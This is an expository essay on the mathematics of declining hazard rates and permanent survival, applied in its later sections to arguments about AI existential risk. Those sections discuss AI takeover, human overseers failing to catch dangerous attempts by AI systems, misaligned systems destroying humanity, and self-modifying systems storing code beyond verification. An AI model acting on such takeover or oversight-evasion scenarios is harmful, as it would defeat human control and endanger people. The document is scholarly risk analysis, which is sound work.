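To calculate the years at risk, which express the danger of the whole future in years at the starting hazard, Eubanks makes each year's chance of survival a power of the first year's chance, $p_1$. For geometric decline, the successive chances are

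$$p_1,\quad p_1^{\,b},\quad p_1^{\,b^2},\quad p_1^{\,b^3},\ \dots$$

with $b$ between zero and one. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the chance of permanent survival is $p_1$ to the power $1+b+b^2+\dots$, which is $1/(1-b)$. With $b=0.6$, surviving forever is exactly as likely as surviving two and a half years at the starting risk.

The same method works for power laws. The exponents become $1,\ 1/2^p,\ 1/3^p$ and so on, and their sum is the number of years at risk. For $p=2$, the sum is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64 years. As $p$ approaches one, the sum grows without limit, and Eubanks shows it is always at least $1/(p-1)$.

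The number of years at risk does not depend on the starting hazard, so it measures the decline alone. The chance of permanent survival depends on both the starting hazard and the decline.

| Decline | Years at risk | Permanent survival, starting at 1% | Permanent survival, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $p=2$ | 1.64 | 98.4% | 84.1% |
| Halves every year | 2 | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Power law, $p=1.5$ | 2.61 | 97.4% | 75.9% |
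| Falls by a fifth every year | 5 | 95.1% | 59.0% |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| Power law, $p=1.1$ | 10.6 | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| Falls by 1% every year | 100 | 36.6% | 0.003% |
| Power law, $p=1.01$ | 100.6 | 36.4% | 0.002% |

If they start at the same level, a hazard that falls by 10% every year and one that follows a power law with $p=1.1$ add up to almost the same total risk, but the timing is very different. The first hazard has 65% of its total risk in the first ten years and practically none after the first century. The power law has only 25% in the first ten years. Nearly half its risk comes after year 1,000, and almost a quarter comes after year 1,000,000, so a society that went a million years without a catastrophe would still have that quarter ahead of it.

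### Harmonic decline

For harmonic decline, the simplest schedule is $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, with hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of getting through period $t$ is $t/(t+1)$, and the product again cancels:

$$S(T) = \frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

The chance of survival is 1% after 99 periods and 0.1% after 999. It goes to zero because the hazards have an infinite sum. Laplace's rule of succession assigns these same hazards when the risk is constant but its size is unknown.

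The catastrophe is certain to happen, but the average wait for it is infinite. The expected number of periods survived is the sum of the chances of surviving at least one period, at least two, and so on, which here is $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$. The sum is infinite because a few worlds last so long that they raise the average without limit. With a constant hazard of 1%, by contrast, the average wait is 100 periods.

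Someone who lives under harmonic decline always has evidence that things are improving. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) studies the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures the longer they have lasted. One of its main examples is the continuous version of harmonic decline, which has the survival curve $S(t)=t_0/t$, where $t_0$ is the current age. The chance of reaching three times the current age is one third, and the chance of reaching four times it is one quarter. At any age, the chance of reaching twice that age is one half. A civilization that has lasted 1,000 years has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and if it does, an even chance of lasting 2,000 more.

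Its chance of lasting forever is zero throughout. With summable hazards, that chance starts above zero and grows with age, as Ord observes in a note. For the schedule $1/(t+1)^2$, it is one half at the start. After $T$ safe periods it is

$$\frac{1/2}{S(T)} = \frac{T+1}{T+2},$$

which is two thirds after one period, 90% after eight and 99% after 98. In both worlds a long safe record is good news about the next period or the next thousand, but only in the summable one does it bring permanent survival any closer.

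Harmonic hazards can also start lower. If $h_t = a/t$ for a small constant $a$, each factor $1-a/t$ is close to $e^{-a/t}$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$ is close to $\ln T + 0.577$, so

$$S(T) \approx e^{-a(\ln T + 0.577)} = e^{-0.577a}\,T^{-a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in time multiplies the chance of survival by $10^{-a}$. This reduces the chance by 90% if $a=1$, by 68% if $a=0.5$ and by only 2.3% if $a=0.01$. In the last case, the chance of survival halves only when the elapsed time grows by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so the certainty of eventual catastrophe may have little practical importance.

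If $a$ is larger than one, the first few values of $a/t$ are too large to be hazards, but we can start the schedule a little later. With $h_t = 2/(t+2)$, the product cancels to $2/((T+1)(T+2))$, so the probability of survival falls roughly as $1/T^2$. After 100 periods it is 0.02%, compared with 0.99% for $h_t = 1/(t+1)$. The average wait for a catastrophe is now finite. In Ord's continuous version of this case, the expected remaining life always equals the age already reached.

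Harmonic decline is so close to the dividing line that a modest safeguard can make permanent survival possible. Sandberg and Armstrong note that one backup copy is enough. Suppose two copies each face a hazard of $1/(t+1)$, they fail independently, and a surviving copy always replaces a lost one before the next period. Both fail in the same period with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, so the chance of permanent survival rises from zero to one half. This gain depends mostly on the assumption of independence, and a danger that destroys both copies at once could eliminate it.

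### The edge of summability

Permanent survival can be impossible even when the hazard falls faster than $1/t$. The mathematician Louis Olivier got the equivalent point about infinite sums wrong in 1827, as Niculescu and Prăjitură (2012) recount in *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series*. Applied to hazards, his claim was that steadily falling hazards have a finite sum exactly when $t\,h_t$ goes to zero.

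Half of that claim is true. If the hazards never rise, then each of the $t$ hazards from period $t+1$ to period $2t$ is at least $h_{2t}$, so their sum is at least $t\,h_{2t}$. When the total over all time is finite, this sum must go to zero as $t$ grows, and therefore $t\,h_t$ does too. Anyone who thinks the hazard falls steadily but is always at least one in $1{,}000t$ in year $t$ must therefore expect eventual catastrophe.

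The test works only for hazards that never rise. Niculescu and Prăjitură give a sequence equal to $\ln t/t$ when $t$ is a perfect square and $1/t^2$ otherwise. At the squares, $t\,h_t$ equals $\ln t$ and grows without limit, but the squares are rare enough that the sum is still finite. A world can therefore have infinitely many periods in which the hazard exceeds $1/t$ and still have a chance of surviving forever.

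Niels Henrik Abel refuted the other half of Olivier's claim in 1828 with the sequence $1/(t\ln t)$. Multiplying it by $t$ gives $1/\ln t$, which goes to zero. But the area under the curve is

$$\int_2^T \frac{dx}{x\ln x} = \ln\ln T - \ln\ln 2,$$

which grows without limit. Squaring the logarithm is enough to make the area finite:

$$\int_2^T \frac{dx}{x(\ln x)^2} = \frac{1}{\ln 2} - \frac{1}{\ln T} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44.$$

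If a world has reached year 100 and its hazard rate from then on is $1/(t\ln t)$, its chance of surviving to year $T$ is $\ln 100/\ln T$. That chance is 50% at year 10,000 and 25% at year 100 million, halving each time the year is squared. If the rate is instead $1/(t(\ln t)^2)$, the chances at those dates are 89.7% and 85.0%, and the chance never falls below about 80.5%.

The logarithm matters because $\ln t$ grows in proportion to the number of times $t$ has doubled. The hazard $1/(t\ln t)$ therefore puts risk proportional to $1/n$ into the $n$th doubling. The risk per doubling declines harmonically, so its sum is infinite. With the squared logarithm, the risk in the $n$th doubling is proportional to $1/n^2$, which is summable.

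The same pattern repeats indefinitely. The hazards $1/(t\ln t\,\ln\ln t)$ have an infinite sum, but squaring the last factor in the denominator makes the sum finite. Multiplying the original denominator by $\ln\ln\ln t$ gives another such pair. At every stage, the sum is finite only if the power on the last logarithm is greater than one.

The two sums with $\ln\ln t$ behave almost identically over any observable period. Niculescu and Prăjitură quote figures from G. H. Hardy's book *Orders of Infinity*. The infinite sum does not pass 10 until it has more than $10^{10^{100}}$ terms. The finite one comes to about 38.43, but it takes about $10^{3.14\times 10^{86}}$ terms to get the first two decimals right. No one could tell from a record of past hazards which of the two sums described their world.

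There is also no slowest summable decline. Ash and Plaza (2020), in *No existe una serie convergente que sea la mayor* ("There is no largest convergent series"), give a short proof of this result, which they credit to the nineteenth-century mathematician Paul du Bois-Reymond. Take any positive hazards with a finite sum, and let $R_t = h_t + h_{t+1} + \dots$ be the total hazard still to come at the start of period $t$. Now replace each hazard with the larger number

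$$h_t' = \frac{h_t}{\sqrt{R_t}}.$$

If $R_1$ is more than one, the first few new hazards may be smaller than the old ones, but this makes no difference in the long run. Since $R_t$ goes to zero, the new hazards eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the old ones. They stay below one because $R_t$ is at least $h_t$, so $h_t'$ is at most $\sqrt{h_t}$.

To see that their sum is finite, note that $h_t = R_t - R_{t+1}$, which is the width of the interval from $R_{t+1}$ to $R_t$. Throughout that interval the curve $1/\sqrt{x}$ is at least as high as $1/\sqrt{R_t}$. Therefore

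$$h_t' \;\le\; \int_{R_{t+1}}^{R_t} \frac{dx}{\sqrt{x}}.$$

Laid end to end, the intervals for successive periods cover the range from 0 to $R_1$, so the new hazards add up to at most $\int_0^{R_1} dx/\sqrt{x} = 2\sqrt{R_1}$.

If the original hazards decline as $1/t^2$, for example, the remaining hazard is roughly $1/t$, so the new hazards decline roughly as $1/t^{1.5}$. Repeating the step lowers the exponent to about 1.25, then 1.125, but it always stays above one.

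A similar construction works when the sum is infinite. Abel showed that dividing each term by the running total up to that point gives smaller terms whose sum is still infinite. Applied to $1/t$, whose running total is close to $\ln t$, this produces $1/(t\ln t)$. So for every schedule that makes catastrophe certain, there is a much safer one that also makes it certain. Since the earlier construction gives a much more dangerous schedule for every one that allows permanent survival, and that schedule allows it too, no single benchmark curve can be used to determine whether a society's hazards are falling fast enough.

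### Four schedules compared

The following schedules all have a hazard of 1% in the first period.

| Hazard in period $t$ | Survival after 100 periods | Survival after 10,000 periods | Permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $0.01$ | 36.6% | about $2\times10^{-44}$ | 0 |
| Harmonic, $0.01/t$ | 94.9% | 90.7% | 0 |
| Power law, $0.01/t^2$ | 98.37% | 98.36% | 98.36% |
| Geometric, $0.01\times 0.9^{t-1}$ | 90.46% | 90.46% | 90.46% |

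The harmonic schedule is certain to end in catastrophe, but for about 12,600 periods its survival probability is higher than that of the geometric schedule, whose hazard falls by a tenth each period. The geometric hazard declines more slowly at first. In period 10 it is 0.39%, compared with 0.1% for the harmonic hazard, and it doesn't become the smaller of the two until period 35. By then almost all the risk under the geometric schedule has passed, while the harmonic risk keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds the geometric total. If the geometric hazard fell by a fifth each period, as in Garwin's example, the harmonic schedule would have the lower survival probability by period 84.

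## Why does a risk that never falls below some level end in catastrophe, and does AI risk have such a level?

A risk has a floor if its hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero. The hazards then have an infinite sum, so catastrophe is certain in the long run no matter how steeply the risk falls at first. Several arguments made by writers who expect AI to end in catastrophe depend on a floor, or on a danger that keeps returning at full strength, though these writers rarely mention floors.

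### The floor theorem

Let $f$ be the floor. Every hazard is at least $f$, so the chance of getting through any one period is at most $1-f$. Putting this larger number in place of each factor in the product formula gives

$$S(T) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T) \;\le\; (1-f)^T.$$

Since $1-f$ is less than one, the right-hand side goes to zero as $T$ grows. The proof doesn't depend on how far the hazards lie above the floor or how quickly they approach it.

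Suppose the annual risk starts at 1% and falls towards 0.1%, with the excess over 0.1% shrinking by a tenth each year:

$$h_t = 0.001 + 0.009\times 0.9^{t-1}.$$

The excess adds up to $0.009/0.1$, or 0.09, over all time, while the floor keeps adding 0.1 every century forever. The table compares this world with one at a constant 0.1% and with one where the whole risk shrinks by a tenth each year.

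| Years | Survival at a constant 0.1% | Survival if the risk falls from 1% to 0.1% | Survival if the risk falls from 1% towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 82.7% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 33.6% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% | 90.5% |

Reaching the floor sooner would hardly help. If the risk dropped from 1% to 0.1% after a single year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 36.4% instead of 33.6%. Lowering the floor helps much more. With a floor of 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is at most 90.5%, and with a floor of one in a million a year, that limit takes about 693,000 years to fall to 50%.

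A hazard can stay above zero forever without having a floor. In the last column of the table, the risk is above zero in every year but eventually drops below any positive number. Proving that no safeguard is perfect therefore shows only that the hazard stays above zero. But showing that a hazard has no floor does not prove that survival is possible, because a harmonic decline has no floor and still ends in catastrophe.

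### Recurring spikes

The hazard does not have to stay high all the time. Suppose it reaches some fixed level $s$ or more in infinitely many periods, and let $N(T)$ be the number of those periods up to $T$. Each one multiplies the chance of survival by at most $1-s$, and the periods in between can never raise it, so

$$S(T) \;\le\; (1-s)^{N(T)}.$$

As $N(T)$ grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero.

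The spikes in risk can become ever rarer. Say the risk is 10% in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and zero in all other years. The first thousand years contain ten spikes, which leave a 34.9% chance of survival. The first million years contain 20, leaving 12.2%, and the first trillion contain 40, leaving 1.5%. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, even though the average annual risk goes to zero.

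The spacing of the spikes affects only when the risk arrives. Permanent survival depends on how quickly the spikes shrink from one to the next. If they halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the chance of surviving all of them is 81.3%, whether they come every year or every thousand years. If they decline harmonically (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), their sum is infinite and catastrophe eventually happens, however long the calm between them.

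For catastrophe to be certain, the spikes must also be certain to keep coming. Suppose that, given survival so far, a spike occurs in year $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, and that half of all spikes are fatal. The spikes never get milder, but they become rare enough that they eventually stop. The yearly hazards add up to about 0.32, so the chance of permanent survival is between 67.8% and 72.4%.

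### Fallible safeguards

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers could keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or a worldwide ban could. Failing that, the systems might have no goal that involves destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any systems that have such a goal (oversight). The arguments about accumulating risk are mainly directed at oversight, although they think some also raise problems for alignment. The arguments therefore apply to worlds where the other routes have already failed.

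The authors do not treat destruction as certain overall. In their sample calculations, a pessimist gives each route a 10% chance of working if the previous ones fail, and gets a 65.6% probability of destruction. A moderate optimist gives each route 50% and gets 6.25%.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne come closest to establishing a floor with an argument they call bottlenecking, in *AI Safety* (2025). Most safety techniques depend at some point on a fallible person or device, such as a human overseer, a shutdown switch, a regulator or the programmer who writes the monitoring code, and each of these lets some risk through. They go further and write that there is "a realistic hard cap" on how reliable these bottlenecks can get. If no overseer can ever be more than 99.9% reliable over a year, and a single lapse is fatal, then the annual hazard has a floor of 0.1%.

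*AI Safety*, however, defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which need not prevent humanity from recovering and trying again. The paper uses this definition to argue that some safety measures do harm. Its leading example is a climber who is sure to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk only lets her fall from higher up, and a safety measure might likewise only postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. This argument depends on failures being inevitable. But a limit on how reliably people can prevent failures of this kind does not show that irreversible ones are also inevitable, as they would be if the risk of catastrophe never fell below some level.

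The hazard also depends on how often a safeguard is tested, not only on how reliable it is. Suppose an overseer will always miss 1% of dangerous attempts by AI systems, and that one miss is fatal. With ten attempts every year, the annual hazard is 9.6% forever. But if there are ten attempts in the first year and the number halves each year on average, the expected total is 20 attempts, of which the overseer would miss 0.2. The chance of stopping every attempt is at least 80%, even though the overseer never improves. For attempts to become rarer, developers would have to get better at alignment or build fewer dangerous systems. Bottlenecking is more convincing if they do neither, as the oversight argument assumes.

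A limit on one safeguard doesn't have to limit the whole system. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attempts and fail independently, both miss only one attempt in 10,000. Any fixed number of capped safeguards still leaves a floor, though a much lower one, so redundancy can bring the hazard to zero only if people keep adding safeguards. Redundancy also fails if all the safeguards share a weakness. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between the layers of protection make destruction more likely than one might first think.

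Another commentary, Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes a form of protection that may not need human overseers. If many superhuman AI systems exist and don't coordinate much, perhaps none of them can cause a catastrophe alone, just as no single human has been able to. The others might block any system that tried to take control. Dung concludes that a method that starts from a list of survival routes tends to overestimate the danger, since the list may leave some out.

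In their replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a possible fifth route and agree that their estimate is, in principle, an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. They add that the rival systems might fight instead of bargaining, and that it might be easy for a few misaligned ones to destroy humanity whatever the others did. A balance between rivals would remove the human bottleneck, but the hazard would then depend on how long the balance lasted, which Dung does not establish.

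### Near-perfect safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne combine bottlenecking with what they call the perfection barrier. Small risks add up over thousands of years, so long-term survival requires an extremely high standard of safety. If the annual risk were constant, it would have to be about one in 28,500 to give a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

This arithmetic describes what survival requires. It does not show that the hazard has a floor, or give any other reason to think the requirement is out of reach. It also makes the standard look stricter than it is, because only the cumulative hazard has to be small, which is possible even if the early years are dangerous. A risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year gives a 90% chance of surviving forever, although the first year is about 285 times as dangerous as the constant standard would allow.

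The authors add that the risk should tend to grow as AI systems become more powerful, because old safety techniques may not work on new systems. If the risk kept growing indefinitely, the outlook would be worse than with a floor. But this prediction assumes that capability will outpace safety, which optimists dispute, and the need for near-perfect safety is not evidence for it.

*AI Safety* uses the same name, perfection barrier, for the more substantial claim that each further step towards perfection is harder than the last. It illustrates this with darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. Hitting the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again, whereas causing damage takes no precision.

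The comparison does not produce a floor either, since every step remains possible at some price. But it can still make catastrophe certain. Suppose that "ten times as hard" means ten times as much total safety work, and that people do the same amount of work every year. The total then grows in proportion to $t$, and each tenfold increase in the total cuts the hazard tenfold. The result is a harmonic decline, $h_t \propto 1/t$, which is just too slow. If each tenfold cut in the hazard takes 20 times as much work, the decline is slower still:

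$$h_t \propto t^{-1/\log_{10} 20} \approx t^{-0.77}.$$

The conclusion changes if people do more work each year. Suppose they double their yearly effort each time the elapsed time quadruples, so that the total work grows as $t^{1.5}$. Even if each tenfold cut in the hazard takes 20 times the work, the hazard falls as $t^{-1.5/1.30}$, or about $t^{-1.15}$, and its sum is finite. If the dartboard is taken at face value, then, steady effort isn't enough. Whether a society would keep increasing its effort for long enough is partly a question of economics.

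### When danger outruns safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves raise the reply that AI might do much of that work. As systems become more capable, people could use them to make AI safer, and safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call this hope "Optimistic Optimism", to distinguish it from ordinary optimism, which expects only that there will be fewer disasters.

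Safety has to improve fast enough to outweigh the hazard that new capabilities add. Suppose new capabilities alone would raise the hazard by 10% a year, while better safety techniques cut it by 15%. The hazard is then multiplied by $1.10 \times 0.85 = 0.935$ each year. Starting from 1%, the hazards add up to $0.01/0.065$, or about 0.154, and the chance of permanent survival is 85.7%. If safety techniques cut the hazard by only 9% a year, the multiplier is 1.001 and the hazard slowly rises.

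The authors' answer is equilibrium fluctuation. Even if safety is usually ahead, they expect some new capabilities to appear before anyone knows how to control them. Each such period is dangerous, and over a long enough time there will be enough of them to destroy humanity. *AI Safety* compares this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may be stronger most of the time, but one reversal is enough for a disaster.

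This argument for recurring spikes works, by the result above, if the spikes go on forever without shrinking fast enough. Fluctuation alone does not guarantee that, and a simple model shows what else is needed. In the model, safety has a lead over danger, measured in whole steps, that grows or shrinks by one step each year. The catastrophe happens if the lead ever reaches zero. We first assume that the lead grows with probability 60% and shrinks with probability 40%, and we write $q$ for the chance that a lead of one step eventually disappears.

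In the first year, the lead disappears at once with probability 0.4. Otherwise it becomes two steps, and losing it means losing one step and then losing another, which has probability $q^2$. Therefore

$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2.$$

The solutions are $q=1$ and $q=\tfrac23$. The lead grows on average, so losing it is not certain, and $q=\tfrac23$. A five-step lead disappears only if all five steps are lost, which has probability $(2/3)^5$, or 13.2%. So there is an 86.8% chance that the lead is never lost, even though it shrinks in two years out of five on average.

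If growth and shrinkage are equally likely, the equation becomes $q = 0.5 + 0.5\,q^2$. Its only solution is $q=1$, so every lead eventually disappears, however large it was at the start. *AI Safety* describes fluctuation this way, with AI's ability to improve safety "evenly matched" with its potential for harm, and the conclusion follows from that assumption. But a believer in Optimistic Optimism rejects the assumption, and in this model even a slight long-run advantage makes permanent survival possible. If the lead grows in 51% of years, a lead of five steps has an 18% chance of lasting forever, and a lead of 50 steps has an 86% chance.

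The swings in the model stay the same size, which favors the optimist. If reversals became larger as AI became more powerful, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect, a steadily growing lead might not be enough. The lead must also keep growing. If it stayed around a fixed size, and each year brought the same small chance of a reversal large enough to wipe it out, that chance would put a floor under the risk.

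Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a reason why the lead might stop growing. They argue that perfectly safe AI is not an equilibrium, meaning that people would have a reason to move away from it. As long as AI systems seem safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and a developer with a perfectly controlled system could give up a little control for a lot of power. They think this has already happened many times, with systems that had practically no chance of causing serious harm.

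This argument seems to give the paper's best grounds for expecting a floor, although the authors do not put it that way. Suppose developers tolerate a 0.1% annual risk and use any safety gains beyond that to increase capability. The hazard then stays at 0.1% however good the safety techniques become. It would also stay constant under a rule that allowed a fixed risk each month, if developers always used the whole allowance. The argument's weak point is its evidence, since developers who took more risk when the danger was almost nil may behave differently when they think everyone's survival is at stake. There is a floor only if the risk they tolerate never falls below some fixed amount.

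### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy means his comparison of lasting AI control to perpetual motion to cover every safeguard at once. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he says that controlling superintelligence would mean creating the most complex software ever, on the first try, with no bugs, and keeping it that way "for a hundred years or more". He concedes that people can "keep up for a while", but not indefinitely. He thinks the gap in intelligence will eventually become too wide, and that defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness.

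Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as someone who puts the probability of destruction at 99.99% or higher. When Fridman asks for the figure, Yampolskiy first asks about the time frame, and Fridman suggests a century. A constant hazard would have to be about 8.8% a year to make the probability of destruction 99.99% within a century. A small floor would also make catastrophe certain eventually, but it could not justify a probability that high within a century.

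According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down several people's arguments about AI risk into premises, Yampolskiy concludes that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. A guarantee means a 100% chance of permanent survival, which requires every hazard to be exactly zero. Yampolskiy is very likely right that nobody can achieve that. But permanent survival can still be likely without a guarantee, as in the earlier example of a 1% risk that halves every year, where the chance of it is 98.0%.

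According to one of the premises, formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, can approach 100% certainty but never reach it. This counts against a floor, because if verification can get as close as one likes, it sets no minimum level of risk, and the question becomes how quickly it gets closer. The same premise also holds that self-modifying systems are especially hard to verify, and another holds that such a system can always store parts of its code outside itself, where no check on the original would cover them. These are better reasons to expect the risk to persist, because they suggest that new errors could keep appearing after people have fixed the old ones.

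Eubanks sees a similar difficulty for any civilization that relies on intelligence to survive and can modify itself. He illustrates it with the halting problem, for which Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. Such a result rules out a method that works for all programs, but people may still be able to prove things about particular programs they design to be easy to check. We also can't infer a probability of failure from it.

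In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at risk. Whether safer AI is good enough depends on how much safer it becomes and how long the improvement continues. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) makes the related claim that every security system eventually fails. That is true of any system that faces a constant risk and stays in place forever, but people can replace a system before it fails. If people replace the system every year and each new one has half the risk of the last, there can be a good chance that none fails during its year of use, even though each would eventually fail if kept forever.

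The article *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a 2024 statement in which Yampolskiy describes the goal as a device that will always guarantee that each new version of an AI system "is just as safe" as the one before. If the first version carried any risk and every later version carried the same risk, the hazard would be constant and the chance of survival would go to zero. For permanent survival to remain possible, new versions must become safer quickly enough for their risks to have a finite sum. This makes the task harder than the one he describes, although it is easier in another way because a good chance of success does not require a guarantee.

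The analogy with physics is weakest here. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines of every design, but nobody has found a comparable law that sets a minimum rate at which safeguards must fail.

### One dangerous transition, or many?

All these arguments depend on the danger recurring. It might instead come from a single event, the arrival of AI systems powerful enough to take control. It would then be a transition risk rather than a state risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits that distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If no danger followed, permanent survival would be possible unless the transition was certain to end in catastrophe.

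One argument for expecting little danger afterwards is that a powerful AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, since a version of itself with different goals would be less likely to achieve it. If the system starts out willing to let humanity live, it should therefore stay willing, and it could prevent others from building more dangerous systems.

A hidden flaw that some rare situation would trigger does not create a floor if the system either has it from the start or never has it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system has such a flaw, and that the flaw, if present, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The hazard is 1% in the first year. Every safe year makes it less likely that the flaw exists, so the hazard falls to 0.09% by year 51. At the start, the chance of permanent survival is 80%. The hazard would have a floor if the system could develop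 new flaws with the same probability every year.

A more serious objection is that the transition may not be the last. The system might upgrade itself or design successors, and each time it would have to solve the alignment problem again. If each new generation carries a 1% risk and there is no final generation, catastrophe is certain. If each generation is better at the task than the last, and the risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the chance that every transition goes well is again 81.3%. So even if AI risk is not a one-time risk, the pessimist may still be wrong, because the risks of a series of transitions may add up to a finite total.

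The danger could also persist without any further advances in AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, which are sudden events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions caused by AI interact and gradually weaken political and economic systems, until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed.

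Vredenburgh, in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, uses financial crises to explain how risk can accumulate. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as only a few were short of cash, they could borrow from the others, so nothing alarming happened and nobody tightened the rules. Past a certain point, the whole system was fragile. She concludes that a technical plateau, where AI stops becoming more capable, would not remove the accumulative risk, because society would still depend on the systems it already had.

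If widespread use of AI left society permanently more fragile, and serious shocks kept occurring at a steady rate, the hazard would have a floor even long after the transition to powerful AI. But people can measure and repair fragility. Vredenburgh notes that central banks responded to the financial crisis with stress tests, which estimate how well a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and she calls for similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI. Fragility would create a floor only if repairs stopped working, or people stopped making them, while society was still fragile enough to face a fixed chance of irreversible collapse.

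### What the floor premise requires

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that their challenges to alignment are reasons to lower its probability of success, not proof that it will fail. They agree that conflict need not end in destruction, but point out that they are considering thousands of years. Such a long time frame makes a risk more serious if it persists, but does not establish that it will persist.

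To establish the floor premise, a defender would have to name a positive number and show that the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is at least that high in every future year that humanity reaches. Evidence that today's safeguards fail is not enough, since it concerns the hazard's present level, not the lowest it could ever reach. For bottlenecking, the defender would need to show that some safeguard with limited reliability will always be the last protection against catastrophe, that people can never add another one that fails independently, and that dangerous attempts will never die out. For the argument from developers' behaviour, the defender would need to show that there is a minimum level of risk that developers will always be willing to take, even after they have seen how much is at stake.

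Someone who concedes that AI risk has no minimum level can still argue that recurring spikes in risk would eventually end in catastrophe. This argument requires an endless series of dangerous episodes, whether from new capabilities, new generations of AI or shocks to a weakened society. It also requires a reason why the risks in successive episodes would not shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Fallible safeguards and fluctuating progress make such a series conceivable, but none of the arguments above shows that it would never end or that its risks would stay large enough to make the sum infinite.

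## What could make the hazard fall fast enough?

Permanent survival requires something to keep pushing the hazard down quickly enough for its sum to be finite. The absence of a floor doesn't guarantee this. Writers have proposed backup copies, protections that outlast the people who build them, and economic growth, which makes safety easier to afford.

### Independent copies

Sandberg and Armstrong suppose that something exists in $N$ copies, such as sets of data or settlements that can each support themselves. Each copy has a chance $\mu$ of failing in every period, independently of the others, and people rebuild any lost copy from a surviving one before the next period begins. Everything is lost only if all $N$ copies fail in the same period, so the hazard is $\mu^N$. If $\mu$ is 10%, the hazard is 10% with one copy, 1% with two and 0.1% with three.

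With a fixed number of copies $N$, the hazard never falls below $\mu^N$, so the number of copies has to keep growing. In an example from Eubanks, someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, and adds another drive every year. The yearly hazard is then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, which gives the data a 28.9% chance of lasting forever.

Much slower growth is enough. Suppose people add one copy each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of $a$, so that $N(t) = \log_a t$. Writing $\mu$ as $a^{\log_a \mu}$ gives

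$$\mu^{\log_a t} = a^{(\log_a \mu)(\log_a t)} = t^{\,\log_a \mu} = t^{-\ln(1/\mu)/\ln a}.$$

The hazard follows a power law, which is summable when the power $\ln(1/\mu)/\ln a$ is greater than one. This happens exactly when $a$ is less than $1/\mu$.

The number of copies has to be whole, but rounding doesn't change the result. With $\mu = 10\%$ and $a = 5$, there is one copy in years 1 to 4, two in years 5 to 24, three in years 25 to 124, and so on. These stages contribute 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, and each later stage contributes half as much as the previous one. The total is 0.8, and the chance of permanent survival is 43.9%. If people added a copy only when the elapsed time had grown tenfold, every stage would contribute 0.9, and the chance of permanent survival would be zero.

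The fivefold schedule needs only nine copies in year one million. On average, 0.9 of them fail each year, so replacing them takes less than one new copy a year. A fraction $1-\mu$ of the copies survives each period, so each survivor has to become $1/(1-\mu)$ copies, or about 1.11 here, to make up for the losses. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula instead gives a long-run copying rate of $1/\mu$, which would be ten.

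If the copies become safer over time, their number may not have to grow. A second copy turns a hazard of $1/t$ into $1/t^2$, which is why one backup was enough in the earlier example of harmonic decline. In general, if each copy's hazard is proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, $N$ copies have a joint hazard proportional to $t^{-\alpha N}$, which is summable whenever $N$ is greater than $1/\alpha$.

Suppose each copy has a hazard of $0.1/\sqrt{t}$, so that $\alpha$ is one half. A single copy has about two chances in a billion of lasting 10,000 years. Two copies have a joint hazard of $0.01/t$, which gives a 90.7% chance of lasting that long but no chance of lasting forever. Three copies have a joint hazard of $0.001/t^{1.5}$, which gives a 99.7% chance of lasting forever.

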